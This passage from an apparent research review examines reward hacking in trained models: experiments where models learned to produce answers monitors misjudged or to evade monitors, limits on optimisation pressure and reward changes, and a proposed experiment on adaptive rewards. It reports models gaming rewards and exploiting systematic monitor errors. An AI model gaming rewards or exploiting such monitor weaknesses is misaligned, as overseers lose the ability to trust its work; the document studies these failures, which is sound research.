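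On the coding task, most runs with a simple penalty still ended in reward hacking, because the model learned to produce answers that the monitor misjudged. Wong and colleagues then simulated other monitors by randomly reversing some of the correct verdicts. Simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher.

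This experiment separates noise from bias more clearly than any other described here. An agent cannot exploit random errors, because no change in its behaviour makes them more frequent. Wong and colleagues estimate that a hack earned 0.8 on average under the 90% monitor, compared with about 1.25 for a genuine attempt. Real monitors make systematic errors, which an agent can learn to cause, so a monitor's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it will work.

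Wong and colleagues' results suggest that training the agent with one judge and scoring schemes with another only partly protects the controller. In three runs where the training judge's accuracy fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30% to 34%, although the model had never trained against them.

Stronger penalties reduced reward hacking more, but with one type of monitor they also made the model more likely to learn to evade it. Easier training problems also reduced hacking. Without a monitor, 60% of runs on the easiest problems ended in reward hacking, compared with all runs on the hardest. Some improved monitors returned hacking to its level before training, but no method eliminated it without some loss of performance.

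### Limiting how far the agent and the rewards can move

All these defences try to improve the signal, but a principal can also limit how strongly the agent optimises it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies rewards that depend only on outcomes. It gives conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent needs an impractical amount of information about its designer's wishes to avoid catastrophe. It also proves a result called "Goldilocks' Law", that with the right limit on optimisation, an agent can do better than an uninformed one even if its reward contains very little of this information.

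Their limit works like the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. They multiply the reward by a number, the optimisation pressure, and a higher number lets the agent move further. In an invented example, an agent starts with three behaviours:

- ordinary behaviour, with probability 0.899 and both reward and true value 0;
- helpful behaviour, with probability 0.1 and both reward and true value 1;
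- an exploit, with probability 0.001, reward 2 and true value −1.

| Optimisation pressure | Average reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 1.56 | −0.19 |
| 8 | 1.97 | −0.93 |

The reward rises throughout, so the principal cannot use it to decide where to stop. Marklund and colleagues prove that a suitable pressure exists but do not explain how to find it. The principal would need to measure true value independently at several levels of pressure. Limiting the pressure also gives up some benefit. At a pressure of 3, the agent achieves less than half the benefit of consistently helpful behaviour. The coding experiment did not limit the pressure in this way.

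A principal could also limit the rewards themselves, for example by forbidding the controller to change any reward by more than a small amount in one round. But because GRPO rescales rewards, even a small change can have a large effect if it alters the order of two rewards. When an uncaught error earns 0.1, raising the reward for abstaining from 0.09 to 0.11 makes the solver learn to prefer abstaining instead of the error. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.55 makes no difference in a group that contains only these two outcomes.

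A useful limit would therefore restrict changes to the order of outcomes as well as to the numbers. This would also have a drawback, because in the coding experiment, a controller that could not change the default's order would have lost the four profiles that probably taught the solver to abstain.

### Is a changing reward harder to exploit?

Supporters of adaptive rewards can reply that a fixed reward is easier to exploit, because an agent has the whole run to find its weaknesses. When the reward scheme changes, a trick that worked under one scheme may stop working under the next. In the coding experiment, once the auditor fell silent, the solver could earn reward from wild guesses under the default profile but not under the profile that penalised silent failures.

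Switching between reward schemes helps only against loopholes that the schemes do not share. The eight coding profiles assign different numbers to the same outcomes, but they all use the same tests to decide which programs are correct. A wrong program that passes those tests counts as correct under every profile, so switching profiles does not discourage it. Rotating the tests or the judges would be more promising, but Wong and colleagues found that accuracy fell even for judges their models had never trained against, which suggests that separate judges can share weaknesses too. An agent may also learn a behaviour that does well on average across the schemes.

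Marklund and colleagues prove their theorems about catastrophe only for objectives that the designer fixes in advance. They expect continual updating to help, because the designer can respond to what the agent does, but they leave open when it would be enough. In their account, updating helps by adding new information about what the designer wants. A controller that reshuffles existing rewards based on a faulty measurement adds little such information.

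An experiment could settle this question by building two known loopholes into a task, one that earns reward under only some reward profiles and one that earns it under all of them. Researchers would train agents under each fixed profile, a fixed average of the profiles, random switching between profiles, and a bandit controller. Each condition would need the same amount of compute and several random seeds. They would count exploits with an independent check that neither the agents nor the controller could use.

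If changing rewards are harder to exploit, random switching should produce fewer exploits of the first loophole than the fixed average does. The bandit would add a benefit only if it produced fewer exploits than random switching. No method should have much effect on the second loophole unless its controller receives independent evidence of correctness. The runs would need to continue well past the point where agents under fixed rewards discover the loopholes, because switching might only delay the discovery. An easier first step would be to run the accepted programs from the existing coding experiment on additional tests and compare how many fail under the adaptive and fixed rewards.
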